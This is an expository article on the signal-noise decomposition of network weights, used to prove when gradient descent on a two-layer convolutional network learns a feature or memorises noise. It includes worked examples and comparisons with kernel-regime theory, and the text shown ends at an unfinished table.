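# Signal-noise decomposition of network weights: a method for analysing gradient descent on non-convex losses

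## The problem: a network that can fit its data by learning or by memorising

The signal-noise decomposition is a technique for proving what gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, does to a network's weights. It splits the movement of each weight vector into a part along the feature that determines the label and a part along the irrelevant content of each training example. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to determine whether a network that fits its training set has learned the feature or memorised the examples, for one kind of data. The proofs cover small networks on artificial data, so they do not by themselves show that a large network trained on photographs or text behaves the same way.

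### Why a low training loss settles little

A neural network is a function $f(W, x)$ of an input $x$ and a long list of adjustable numbers $W$, its weights. Training means looking for weights that make a loss small, where the loss measures how badly the outputs match the labels of $n$ training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights $W^{(0)}$ and repeats one step:

$$W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)} - \eta \,\nabla L_S(W^{(t)}).$$

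Here $L_S$ is the average loss over the training set $S$. The gradient $\nabla L_S$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

If a loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, every local minimum is a global minimum, and the midpoint between two minima is also a minimum. A network's loss is not convex in its weights. Swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, so minima come in copies, and averaging the weights of two copies usually gives a much worse network. Gradient descent could in principle get stuck at a high loss, but large networks mostly reach a training loss near zero. The difficulty is that very different networks can have that same loss.

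Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image network called Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without any explicit regularisation (measures to discourage overfitting), it classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give with ten classes.

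A network can also generalise poorly after fitting true labels perfectly. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained ResNet18, another image network, on corrupted copies of the CIFAR10 images with random labels, then continued from those weights on the real images with the real labels. The network fitted the training set perfectly but scored only 56.0% on the test set. From an ordinary random start, plain SGD also fitted the training set perfectly and scored 84.8%. While training on the real data, the pretrained network's weights moved a distance of only about a fifth of their final length, compared with roughly 0.95 of it from a random start, so SGD had found a perfect fit close to where it began. Adding data augmentation and a penalty on large weights nearly closed the gap in test accuracy (94.7% against 94.2%). The starting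 point and the training procedure therefore determine which perfect fit the network reaches, and any account of generalisation has to include them.

### Benign overfitting, and the models where theory could explain it

Many networks fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, although textbook statistics treats such a fit as a warning. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, called this benign overfitting, which means that a model fits the training set almost perfectly and predicts new examples nearly as well as possible. In harmful overfitting, the fit is just as good, but the error on new examples stays above a constant. Some authors prefer "benign interpolation", since "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

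Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the flexibility of the whole class of models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this fails for networks that can memorise their data. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all labels is wrong at random. No classifier can then err on less than $p$ of new labels, while a perfect fit has zero training error, so the gap is at least $p$ however much data one collects. They also object to the popular alternative explanation, that training prefers "simple" fits and simple fits generalise, because they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to its error on new data. A proof that computes the test error directly, for specified data and a specified algorithm, avoids that objection but covers only those data.

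Linear regression was the natural place to start. With more weights than examples, there are many perfect fits. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that the training data fix the solution only up to the null space of the data matrix, so one can add any vector perpendicular to all the training inputs without changing a training prediction. Gradient descent from zero still has a definite end point. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, and that space contains exactly one perfect fit, the one of smallest length. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives this well-known fact as the usual reason for studying minimum-length solutions. One can therefore write down the end point and calculate its error without following the path of training.

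Bartlett and colleagues did that calculation. The fitted weights must absorb the errors in the labels, which does little harm when the errors can spread thinly over many input directions of low variance. For a suitable cut-off $k$, let $R$ be the effective number of directions that remain after removing the $k$ of largest variance, defined as the square of the remaining directions' summed variances divided by the sum of their squared variances. Label noise adds about $k/n + n/R$ to the error, up to constants, so overfitting is benign only if the remaining directions far outnumber the $n$ examples.

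For a network nobody has such a formula for the end point. One way round this is to make the network behave like a linear model. If the weights barely move during training, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

$$f(W,x) \approx f(W^{(0)},x) + \langle \nabla_W f(W^{(0)},x),\; W - W^{(0)} \rangle.$$

The gradient at the start now serves as a fixed list of features of $x$, and training only adjusts their coefficients. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the inner product of these gradients for two inputs, which they called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). They proved that as the layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel tends to a fixed limit and stays constant during training. The loss is non-convex in the weights but convex in the function the network computes, so with a constant kernel, training the function amounts to descent on a convex loss.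 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how the proofs for networks of finite width rely on two conditions that maintain each other. If the initial kernel is well conditioned and the weights stay near their start, the kernel hardly changes. If the kernel stays well conditioned, the loss falls fast enough that the weights stay near their start. Training under these conditions is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

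Those theorems prove convergence on a non-convex loss, but they do not cover feature learning, in which the features themselves adapt to the data. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that almost any parametric model trains lazily if it is scaled suitably and its output starts near zero. Lazy training therefore results from the choice of scale and is not specific to neural networks. The scale of the initial weights matters in the same way. In the synthetic experiments of *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), small initial weights led to feature learning and a low test loss, while larger ones moved training towards the kernel regime and a higher test loss.

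Karp, Winston and colleagues proved in *Local Signal Adaptivity* (2021) that a convolutional network can outperform its tangent kernel on data much like those of the signal-noise proofs, in which one patch of the input carries the label and all the others are random noise. A network with a single trained filter learns to suppress the noise and errs on at most 1% of new inputs. The corresponding tangent kernel errs on at least 10%, whatever its coefficients, as long as its number of channels stays bounded. A wider kernel might do better, but their experiments suggest that limited width does not fully explain the gap. They pasted CIFAR images onto increasingly noisy backgrounds, and at the highest noise level the network kept at least 96% of its noise-free accuracy on all four datasets, while the kernel kept between 70% and 93%. On a smaller digit-recognition task, the infinitely wide kernel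 degraded too. A follow-up, *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023), gave kernel machines a way to learn features and found that they then handled the noise much as networks do, which points to the kernel's fixed features as the cause.

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) found that fully connected networks generally did better in the kernel regime, while convolutional networks did not. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual description of this regime, defining features in a way that lets them evolve even under lazy training. Neither point supplies a proof for a convolutional network whose weights move far from their initial values, which Cao and colleagues set out to provide.

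### The two-patch data and the two-layer network

To prove that a network has learned the right feature, one needs data in which the right feature is known. Cao and colleagues use inputs made of two patches, $x = (x^{(1)}, x^{(2)})$, each a vector of $d$ numbers. The recipe for one example is:

1. Draw the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Draw a noise vector $\xi$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_p^2$ in each direction perpendicular to $\mu$.
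3. Put $y\mu$ in one patch, chosen at random, and $\xi$ in the other.

The signal vector $\mu$ is fixed across examples, and only its sign changes with the label. The noise vector $\xi_i$ is drawn separately for each training example $i$ and is independent of $y_i$. The data model is a simplified version of a photograph, in which some regions show the object and the rest is background. The assumption that the noise is perpendicular to $\mu$ is a convenience. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops it and uses Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_p^2$ in all $d$ directions. The paper also flips a fraction of the labels. Without flipped labels, a perfect classifier exists.

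The network has $m$ filters for each class. A filter $w_{j,r}$ is a weight vector of length $d$, where $j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the class and $r$ runs from 1 to $m$. The network applies every filter to both patches, so it makes no difference which patch holds the signal:

$$F_j(W_j,x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big[\sigma\big(\langle w_{j,r},x^{(1)}\rangle\big)+\sigma\big(\langle w_{j,r},x^{(2)}\rangle\big)\Big], \qquad f(W,x)=F_{+1}(W_{+1},x)-F_{-1}(W_{-1},x).$$

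The activation is $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$, a smoothed version of ReLU, which is the case $q=1$. (The symbol $\sigma$ without a subscript means the activation, and $\sigma_p$ means the noise level.) Training changes only the filters, while the second-layer weights that combine their outputs stay fixed at $+1/m$ and $-1/m$. Each entry of each filter starts as a small Gaussian random number with variance $\sigma_0^2$. The predicted label is the sign of $f$.

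Training minimises the average logistic loss,

$$L_S(W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i f(W,x_i)\big), \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The argument $z=y_i f(W,x_i)$ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss never reaches zero, so "fitting the data" means driving it below any chosen $\epsilon$. The loss derivative is $\ell'(z)=-1/(1+e^{z})$, which equals $-1/2$ at $z=0$, roughly where training begins, and about $-0.007$ at $z=5$. This derivative scales each example's contribution to the gradient, so an example the network already fits well has almost no effect on the weights, while a badly misclassified one is scaled by a factor of magnitude close to 1. Test loss is the expected value of $\ell$ on a new example, and test error is the probability of a wrong sign.

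One ratio compares the two patches. The squared length of $\xi$ is a sum of about $d$ independent squares averaging $\sigma_p^2$ each, so in high dimension its length is very nearly $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

For example, if $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma_p=0.01$, each coordinate of the noise is small, but the noise vector has length about 1. A signal vector of length 0.5 then gives an SNR of about 0.5.

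### Two networks with the same training loss

One can construct two settings of the filters that fit these data equally well. In the signal network, every filter of class $+1$ equals $c\mu/\|\mu\|_2^2$ for some $c>0$, and every filter of class $-1$ equals $-c\mu/\|\mu\|_2^2$. The noise patch is perpendicular to $\mu$, so it contributes nothing. The signal patch gives $f(W,x)=y\,c^q$ on both training and new examples.

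The noise network uses a vector $v$ with $\langle v,\xi_i\rangle=y_i$ for every training example. These are $n$ linear equations, and the noise vectors lie in the $d-1$ dimensions perpendicular to $\mu$. When $d>n$, the noise vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so some linear combination of them solves the equations. Every filter of class $+1$ equals $cv$, and every filter of class $-1$ equals $-cv$. Since $v$ is perpendicular to $\mu$, the signal patch contributes nothing, and on each training example $f(W,x_i)=y_i\,c^q$, which is also the signal network's output. The two networks therefore have the same training loss.

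Let $d=3$, $n=2$ and $\mu=(1,0,0)$. Suppose the first example has label $+1$ and noise $(0,2,0)$, and the second has label $-1$ and noise $(0,0,2)$. Then $v=(0,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ has inner product $+1$ with the first noise vector and $-1$ with the second, matching the labels. With $q=3$ and $c=2$, both networks have a loss of about 0.0003 on each example. On a new example with label $+1$ and noise $(0,-1,1)$, the signal network again outputs 8, but the noise network outputs $-8$, which has the wrong sign and gives a loss of about 8. Over many new examples, the noise network's predictions are no better than chance, because the new noise is independent of the new label.

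Gradient descent does not have to end at either extreme, because a filter can contain some of $\mu$ and some of each $\xi_i$ at once. What matters is which part grows large enough to fit the data first. To state the answers, the proofs use a shorthand for sizes:

- $a_n=O(b_n)$ means that $|a_n|$ is at most a constant times $|b_n|$ once $n$ is large.
- $a_n=\Omega(b_n)$ means that $|a_n|$ is at least a positive constant times $|b_n|$ once $n$ is large.
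- $a_n=\Theta(b_n)$ means that both hold, so the two grow at the same rate.

A tilde over any of these symbols hides logarithmic factors.

Cao and colleagues proved that gradient descent on these data can either learn the signal or memorise the noise, depending on the SNR and the number of examples. The training loss falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ in both cases, but the test loss becomes small only when the network learns the signal, and otherwise remains $\Theta(1)$. The distance the weights move, $\|W^{(t)}-W^{(0)}\|_F$, is $O(1)$ in the kernel regime but can grow as a power of $m$ here, so the proof cannot use the first-order expansion and has to follow the filters step by step. This is possible because each step of gradient descent adds to a filter only multiples of $\mu$ and of the $n$ noise vectors.

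## Writing the weights as a signal part and a part for each example

The output $f$ depends on a filter only through the filter's inner products with the two patches. For training example $i$ these patches are $y_i\mu$ and $\xi_i$, and the gradient of an inner product $\langle w,v\rangle$ with respect to $w$ is simply $v$. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\nabla_{w_{j,r}} f(W,x_i)=\frac{j}{m}\Big[\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r},y_i\mu\rangle\big)\,y_i\mu+\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r},\xi_i\rangle\big)\,\xi_i\Big],$$

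where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation. The factor $j$ appears because the filters of class $-1$ enter $f$ with a minus sign. To get the gradient of the loss, multiply by $\ell_i'\,y_i$, where $\ell_i'$ is the loss derivative on example $i$, and average over the examples. Since $y_i^2=1$, the label drops out of the signal term, and one step of gradient descent is

$$w_{j,r}^{(t+1)}=w_{j,r}^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},y_i\mu\rangle\big)\,j\mu-\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle\big)\,j y_i\,\xi_i .$$

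The coefficients of $\mu$ and the $\xi_i$ are all numbers, so a filter can move only within the span of these $n+1$ vectors, however long training runs. Its component in any direction perpendicular to them keeps its random starting value. With $d=10{,}000$ and $n=100$, for example, 101 numbers describe the whole movement of a filter with 10,000 weights.

Positive and negative examples push a filter in the same direction along $\mu$, because the signal patch changes sign with the label. But the noise vectors are still multiplied by $y_i$, so a filter moves towards the noise of examples in its own class and away from the noise of examples in the other class.

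### The decomposition

Cao and colleagues give names to the $n+1$ numbers. For each filter and each step $t$ they write

$$w_{j,r}^{(t)}=w_{j,r}^{(0)}+j\,\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|_2^{2}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|_2^{2}} .$$

Here $\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}$ is the filter's signal coefficient and $\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}$ is its noise coefficient for training example $i$. Because of the factor $j$, a positive $\gamma$ means that the filter has moved in the useful direction, which is towards $\mu$ for a filter of class $+1$ and towards $-\mu$ for a filter of class $-1$.

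With Gaussian noise and $d>n$, the vectors $\mu,\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ are linearly independent with probability one, so each filter has exactly one set of coefficients. If the vectors were dependent, for example if $\xi_3=\xi_1+\xi_2$, one could shift weight from the third example to the first two without changing the filter, so the amount of example 3 that the filter had memorised would not be well defined.

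The squared lengths in the denominators put signal and noise on a common scale. Take the inner product of both sides with $\mu$. The noise vectors are perpendicular to $\mu$ in this data model, so their terms vanish and

$$\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)}-w_{j,r}^{(0)},\mu\rangle=j\,\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}.$$

The signal coefficient is therefore exactly the change in the activation's input from a signal patch of the filter's own class, and $\rho_{j,r,i}$ is nearly the change in its input from the noise patch of example $i$. A coefficient of about 1 brings the filter's response to the corresponding patch to about 1, whatever the length of the vector, so comparing $\gamma$ with $\rho_i$ directly shows which patch the network relies on. The distance the filter has moved along the vector does depend on that length, so if $\mu$ has length 2, a filter with $\gamma=1$ has moved only 0.5 along it.

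### How the coefficients change at each step

All coefficients start at zero. Matching the gradient step with the decomposition, term by term, gives the rule for the signal:

$$\gamma_{j,r}^{(t+1)}=\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i'^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},y_i\mu\rangle\big)\,\|\mu\|_2^2 .$$

For the noise there are two rules, depending on whether the example's label matches the filter's class:

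$$\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t+1)}=\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{nm}\,\ell_i'^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle\big)\,\|\xi_i\|_2^2\qquad\text{if } y_i=j,$$

$$\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t+1)}=\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}+\frac{\eta}{nm}\,\ell_i'^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle\big)\,\|\xi_i\|_2^2\qquad\text{if } y_i=-j.$$

These rules are correct because coefficients computed from them reproduce the filter at every step. Only one set of coefficients can do that, so they must be the ones in the decomposition.

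The loss derivative is always negative and the slope of the activation is never negative, which fixes the direction of every update. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ never decreases. An example's noise coefficient never decreases if its label matches the filter's class, and never increases if it does not. This holds for every filter at every training step, regardless of the other filters.

The rules are still coupled, because each loss derivative $\ell_i'$ depends on the network's output on example $i$, and therefore on the coefficients of all $2m$ filters. The first proof to use this method handles the coupling by splitting training into two stages. The first stage ends before the loss derivatives have changed much.

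### One step by hand

As an example, we use a network with one filter per class ($m=1$) and the activation $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^2$, whose slope is $2z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. The theorems of Cao and colleagues apply only to powers above 2, but the square simplifies the arithmetic. The learning rate is 0.1, with $\|\mu\|_2^2=4$ and $\|\xi_i\|_2^2=16$, so the signal vector is half as long as each noise vector. Half of the labels are positive. The filter of class $+1$ starts with an inner product of 0.1 with $\mu$ and 0.2 with $\xi_1$, the noise vector of an example with label $+1$. The network's outputs are close to zero at the start, so every loss derivative is about $-1/2$. For now, we assume that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another.

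On a positive example the signal patch is $\mu$, the inner product is 0.1 and the slope is 0.2. On a negative example the signal patch is $-\mu$, the inner product is $-0.1$ and the slope is zero. Half of the terms in the sum therefore survive, and the signal coefficient grows by

$$\frac{0.1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac12\cdot 0.2\cdot 4=0.02 .$$

Only example 1 contributes to the noise coefficient $\rho_1$. Its slope is 0.4, so the coefficient grows by

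$$\frac{0.1}{n}\cdot\frac12\cdot 0.4\cdot 16=\frac{0.32}{n}.$$

| Inner product of the filter | Start | Growth with $n=4$ | Growth with $n=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| with the signal vector $\mu$ | 0.1 | 0.02 (20%) | 0.02 (20%) |
| with the noise vector $\xi_1$ | 0.2 | 0.08 (40%) | 0.008 (4%) |

With the same signal, noise and network, the filter memorises the noise faster than it learns the signal when there are four examples, but more slowly when there are forty. The loss is an average, so each example contributes with weight $1/n$. Every example contains the signal, so about $n/2$ contributions to $\gamma$ add up and cancel the factor $1/n$. Each noise vector belongs to a single example, so the factor remains. Here the signal grows by a fraction $\eta\|\mu\|_2^2/2$ per step and the noise by $\eta\|\xi_1\|_2^2/n$. Their ratio is $\tfrac{n}{2}\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, which equals 1 at $n=8$.

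Small differences in growth rate compound. If the loss derivatives stayed at $-1/2$, the noise product for $n=4$ would pass 1 after five steps, while the signal product would still be at 0.25. For $n=40$, the signal product would pass 1 after thirteen steps, with the noise product at 0.33. In practice the derivatives shrink as the fit improves, which slows the growth of both products, but by then one is much larger than the other.

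The example depends on the activation being one-sided. With a plain $z^2$, the slope on a negative example would be $-0.2$ instead of zero. The contributions from the two halves of the data would then cancel, and $\gamma$ would not change. The square gives the same output for $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so the signal cannot separate the classes in a network built from it.

One-sidedness also limits how far the signal coefficient can grow in some filters. Suppose the filter of class $+1$ had started with an inner product of $-0.1$ with $\mu$. The negative examples would then be the active ones, and $\gamma$ would again rise by 0.02, taking the product to $-0.08$. Each further step would bring the product 20% closer to zero without crossing it, so $\gamma$ would level off near 0.1. The proof with the smooth activation therefore tracks the largest $\gamma$ among the filters of a class, and assumes there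 are enough filters for some to start with an inner product of the right sign.

Something similar happens to the noise of examples from the other class. If example 3 has label $-1$ and the inner product of the class $+1$ filter with $\xi_3$ starts at 0.2, then for $n=4$ the coefficient $\rho_3$ falls by 0.08 in the first step and by 0.048 in the second. The inner product shrinks towards zero, where the slope vanishes, so $\rho_3$ never drops below $-0.2$. Negative noise coefficients stay about as small as the starting inner products, and only positive ones can grow large enough to fit an example.

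### Overlapping noise vectors and the need for high dimension

In the example the noise vectors were perpendicular, so $\rho_1$ was the whole change in the filter's product with $\xi_1$. For random noise vectors the full expression is

$$\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\xi_i\rangle=\langle w_{j,r}^{(0)},\xi_i\rangle+\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}+\sum_{i'\neq i}\rho_{j,r,i'}^{(t)}\,\frac{\langle\xi_{i'},\xi_i\rangle}{\|\xi_{i'}\|_2^2}.$$

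The last sum contains the cross terms. When a filter memorises example $i'$, its response to example $i$ also shifts, in proportion to the overlap of the two examples' noise vectors. If these shifts were large, a filter could respond strongly to $\xi_i$ without having memorised it, or hardly respond despite a large $\rho_i$. The coefficients would then poorly describe what the network computes.

High dimension keeps the overlaps small. The inner product $\langle\xi_i,\xi_{i'}\rangle$ is a sum of about $d$ terms, each with mean zero and typical size $\sigma_p^2$. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, which leaves a total of around $\sigma_p^2\sqrt d$. Nothing cancels in the squared length of a noise vector, which is about $\sigma_p^2 d$. The ratio of the two is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 when $d=10{,}000$. This is near-orthogonality. In the precise version that Cao and colleagues use,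 with probability at least $1-\delta$ every squared length lies between $\sigma_p^2d/2$ and $3\sigma_p^2d/2$, and every pair of different noise vectors satisfies

$$|\langle\xi_i,\xi_{i'}\rangle|\le 2\sigma_p^2\sqrt{d\,\log(4n^2/\delta)} .$$

The logarithm is the price of covering all pairs at once.

A single cross term is therefore at most $4\sqrt{\log(4n^2/\delta)/d}$ times the size of its coefficient, but there are $n-1$ of them. If no coefficient exceeds some number $\alpha$ in size, their sum is at most of order $n\alpha/\sqrt d$, up to the logarithm. To keep it well below 1, the dimension has to exceed $n^2$ by a factor that depends on $\alpha$ and the logarithm. The condition in the proof is

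$$d\ \ge\ 1024\,\log(4n^2/\delta)\,\alpha^2n^2 ,$$

which keeps the cross terms below $1/4$ in total.

If $n=100$ and the coefficients are about 1, the worst case is that all 99 overlaps have the same sign. With $d=10{,}000$, which is $n^2$, each overlap is about 0.01 and together they add up to about 1, as much as $\rho_i$ itself. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ they add up to about 0.1. If the signs were random, most of the sum would cancel even at $d=10{,}000$, and a dimension not far above $n$ might be enough. But after the first step the coefficients depend on the noise vectors, so the proof cannot treat the signs as independent and adds up absolute values instead. Whether the $n^2$ condition can be relaxed matters a lot for applying these theorems to realistic data.

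Cao and colleagues bound the coefficients by $\alpha=4\log T^*$, where $T^*$ is the longest training time they consider, which may be any polynomial in the parameters of the problem. Once a noise coefficient is large, the network fits that example with confidence and its loss derivative is exponentially small, so even a very large number of further steps adds little to the coefficient. This reasoning uses the bound on the cross terms, which itself assumes that the coefficients are at most $\alpha$. Induction over the training steps avoids the circularity. If the coefficients are at most $\alpha$ up to step $t$, the cross terms are small at step $t$, so the coefficients are still at most $\alpha$ at step $t+1$.

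Keeping the cross terms below a constant is not enough at the start of training, when the inner products are tiny, so the full theorem of Cao and colleagues requires $d$ to be larger than order $n^2$. The theorem sets a lower limit on the initialisation scale $\sigma_0$, which makes the larger of the two typical starting products, $\sigma_0\|\mu\|_2$ and $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d$, at least about $n/\sqrt d$, the size of the accumulated cross terms. It also sets an upper limit on $\sigma_0$, so that the network starts with outputs near zero. For $q=3$ the two limits are compatible only if $d$ is at least about $m^4n^4$, which is the dimension the theorem requires. The ReLU proof by Kou and colleagues has no such lower limit, and the dimension it requires grows with $n$ only as $n^2$ times logarithms.

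Kou and colleagues also allow the noise to overlap with $\mu$, which adds new cross terms. A filter's inner product with $\mu$ now changes by $j\gamma$ plus a contribution from every memorised example, and its inner product with $\xi_i$ gains a contribution from $\gamma$. Because $\langle\xi_i,\mu\rangle$ is only about $\sigma_p\|\mu\|_2$ in size, both contributions are at most of order $\mathrm{SNR}\cdot n\alpha/\sqrt d$ under the conditions of the theorem, again up to logarithms. The SNR in that theorem is below a constant, so a dimension well above $n^2$ keeps these contributions small too.

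Near-orthogonality also keeps a filter's response to new noise small. A new example has a noise vector $\xi$ that no filter has seen, and the part of the filter built from training noise responds to it with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}\,\frac{\langle\xi_i,\xi\rangle}{\|\xi_i\|_2^2}.$$

The new vector is independent of the coefficients, so the signs here are random. With $n$ coefficients of size about 1, the sum is typically around $\sqrt{n/d}$. For $n=100$ and $d=10{,}000$ this is 0.1, compared with about 1 for a memorised example.

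### Earlier proofs that followed inner products

Researchers tracked inner products during training before anyone used the decomposition. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, studied a two-layer network with the leaky ReLU activation, which has a small positive slope $a$ for negative inputs. Their inputs have length at most 1, and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector $w^*$ satisfies $y\langle w^*,x\rangle\ge 1$ on every example. They stack $w^*$ for the neurons with positive output weight and $-w^*$ for the others into one vector $W^*$, and compare two quantities as SGD proceeds.

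The first quantity is the inner product of all the weights with $W^*$. Each update that changes the weights raises it by at least a fixed amount, because the slope is never below $a$. The second is the length of the weight vector. The hinge loss is zero once an example has a margin of 1, so SGD updates the weights only on examples with a smaller margin, and each update increases the squared length by at most a constant. The inner product grows at least in proportion to the number of updates, while the length grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the updates must stop. Their number, $M$, depends on $w^*$, $a$ and the learning rate but not on the number of neurons. The final network depends on at most $M$ examples, which gives a test error of order $M\log n/n$.

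This argument proves both convergence on a non-convex loss and good generalisation in a few steps, but it needs the positive slope. With plain ReLU, Brutzkus and colleagues found local minima that are not global, and the convergence proof no longer applies. The argument also tracks only two numbers for the whole network, the inner product with $W^*$ and the length of the weights, so it cannot show how much of each training example the filters have memorised or on which data the trained network would fail.

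In *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, Chatterji and Long (2020) tracked the inner product of a linear classifier $v$ with $\mu$. Their inputs are single vectors, equal to $\mu$ or $-\mu$ plus noise, and a small fraction of the labels may be wrong. At each step of gradient descent, a correctly labelled example increases $\langle v,\mu\rangle$ by an amount proportional to its current loss, and a wrongly labelled one decreases it. The net change is positive as long as the losses of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other.

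Proving this requires the inputs to be nearly orthogonal. If they were exactly orthogonal and equally long, a step on one example would not change the losses on the others, and all losses would fall at the same rate. For random inputs, an example's effect on itself is of order $d$, while the effects of the other $n$ examples add up to as much as $n\sqrt{d\log n}$, plus a part from the shared $\mu$. The effect on itself is larger only if $d$ is above roughly $n^2\log n$, which Chatterji and Long assume. The $n^2$ condition is therefore older than the signal-noise decomposition and does not come from the non-convexity of networks. Chatterji and Long suspected that it could be improved, and identified the bound on the loss ratios as the bottleneck.

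*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses the setting closest to the later one. Its inputs consist of many patches with Gaussian noise, and each class has two features, either of which identifies it. In the introductory example, 80% of the inputs contain both features of their class and the other 20% contain only one. A two-layer network with a smoothed ReLU quickly learns one feature per class and classifies 90% of the training examples correctly. These examples then have almost no effect on the gradient, and the remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorises them through their noise. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%. Which feature a network learns depends on its random initialisation, so averaging several independently trained networks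 recovers both.

Allen-Zhu and Li had already studied a network that learns a feature and memorises noise in the same training run. They tracked the inner products of the filters with the features and with the noise. Their update for a noise inner product has an error term of order $\eta/\sqrt d$, which comes from the cross terms and can take either sign. An inner product with a noise vector can therefore fall even while the filter is memorising the example containing that noise.

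The earlier example shows how if we keep $n=4$ and add a second example with label $+1$. Its noise vector $\xi_2$ has an inner product of $-1.6$ with $\xi_1$, a tenth of their squared length in size. The filter's product with $\xi_2$ starts at 0.01, and the noise vectors of the two negative examples are perpendicular to both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. The coefficient $\rho_2$ rises by 40% of 0.01, which is 0.004. Meanwhile $\rho_1$ rises by 0.08, which lowers the product with $\xi_2$ by a tenth of that amount, 0.008. The product with $\xi_2$ therefore falls to $0.01+0.004-0.008=0.006$, although both coefficients rise.

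If we track inner products, we have to control such reversals at every step. If we track the coefficients instead, the cross terms appear only inside the slope $\sigma'$, where they can change the size of an update but never its direction. A coefficient that is large at the end of the first stage of training therefore stays large for the rest of training. Using coefficients helps more with the noise than with the signal, because when the noise is perpendicular to $\mu$, $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ equals its starting value plus $j\gamma$ and so is as monotone as $\gamma$.

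Monotonicity of $\gamma$ also depends on correct labels. In an example with a flipped label, the signal patch is $-y_i\mu$, so its term in the update for $\gamma$ has the opposite sign and reduces $\gamma$. Kou and colleagues had to prove separately that the correctly labelled examples outweigh the others at each step. The update rules also assume plain gradient descent. An optimiser such as Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, which generally moves the filters out of the span of $\mu$ and the noise vectors.

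## The first proof: smooth activations and a sharp threshold

With correct labels and plain gradient descent, no coefficient reverses direction, so the outcome depends on which coefficients grow large first. For the activation $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$, Cao and colleagues proved that the product $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ determines which do. Their proof divides training into two stages. In the first, either the signal or the noise coefficients become large while the loss derivatives hardly change. In the second, the training loss falls below $\epsilon$ and the coefficients that were small stay small.

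### The two theorems

Both theorems use the two-patch data without flipped labels, and both need the same conditions, given here up to logarithmic factors:

- The dimension $d$ is at least of order $m^4n^4$ if $q=3$. Other values of $q$ give other powers.
- The number of examples $n$ and the number of filters $m$ are at least some power of $\log d$.
- The learning rate $\eta$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|_2^2$ and at most of order $1/(\sigma_p^2d)$.
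- The initialisation scale $\sigma_0$ lies between a lower and an upper limit. For $q=3$ the upper limit keeps the starting inner products below about $1/(m^2n)$.

With probability at least $1-1/d$, training then reaches a step at which the following holds:

| | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ large | $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ small |
|---|---|---|
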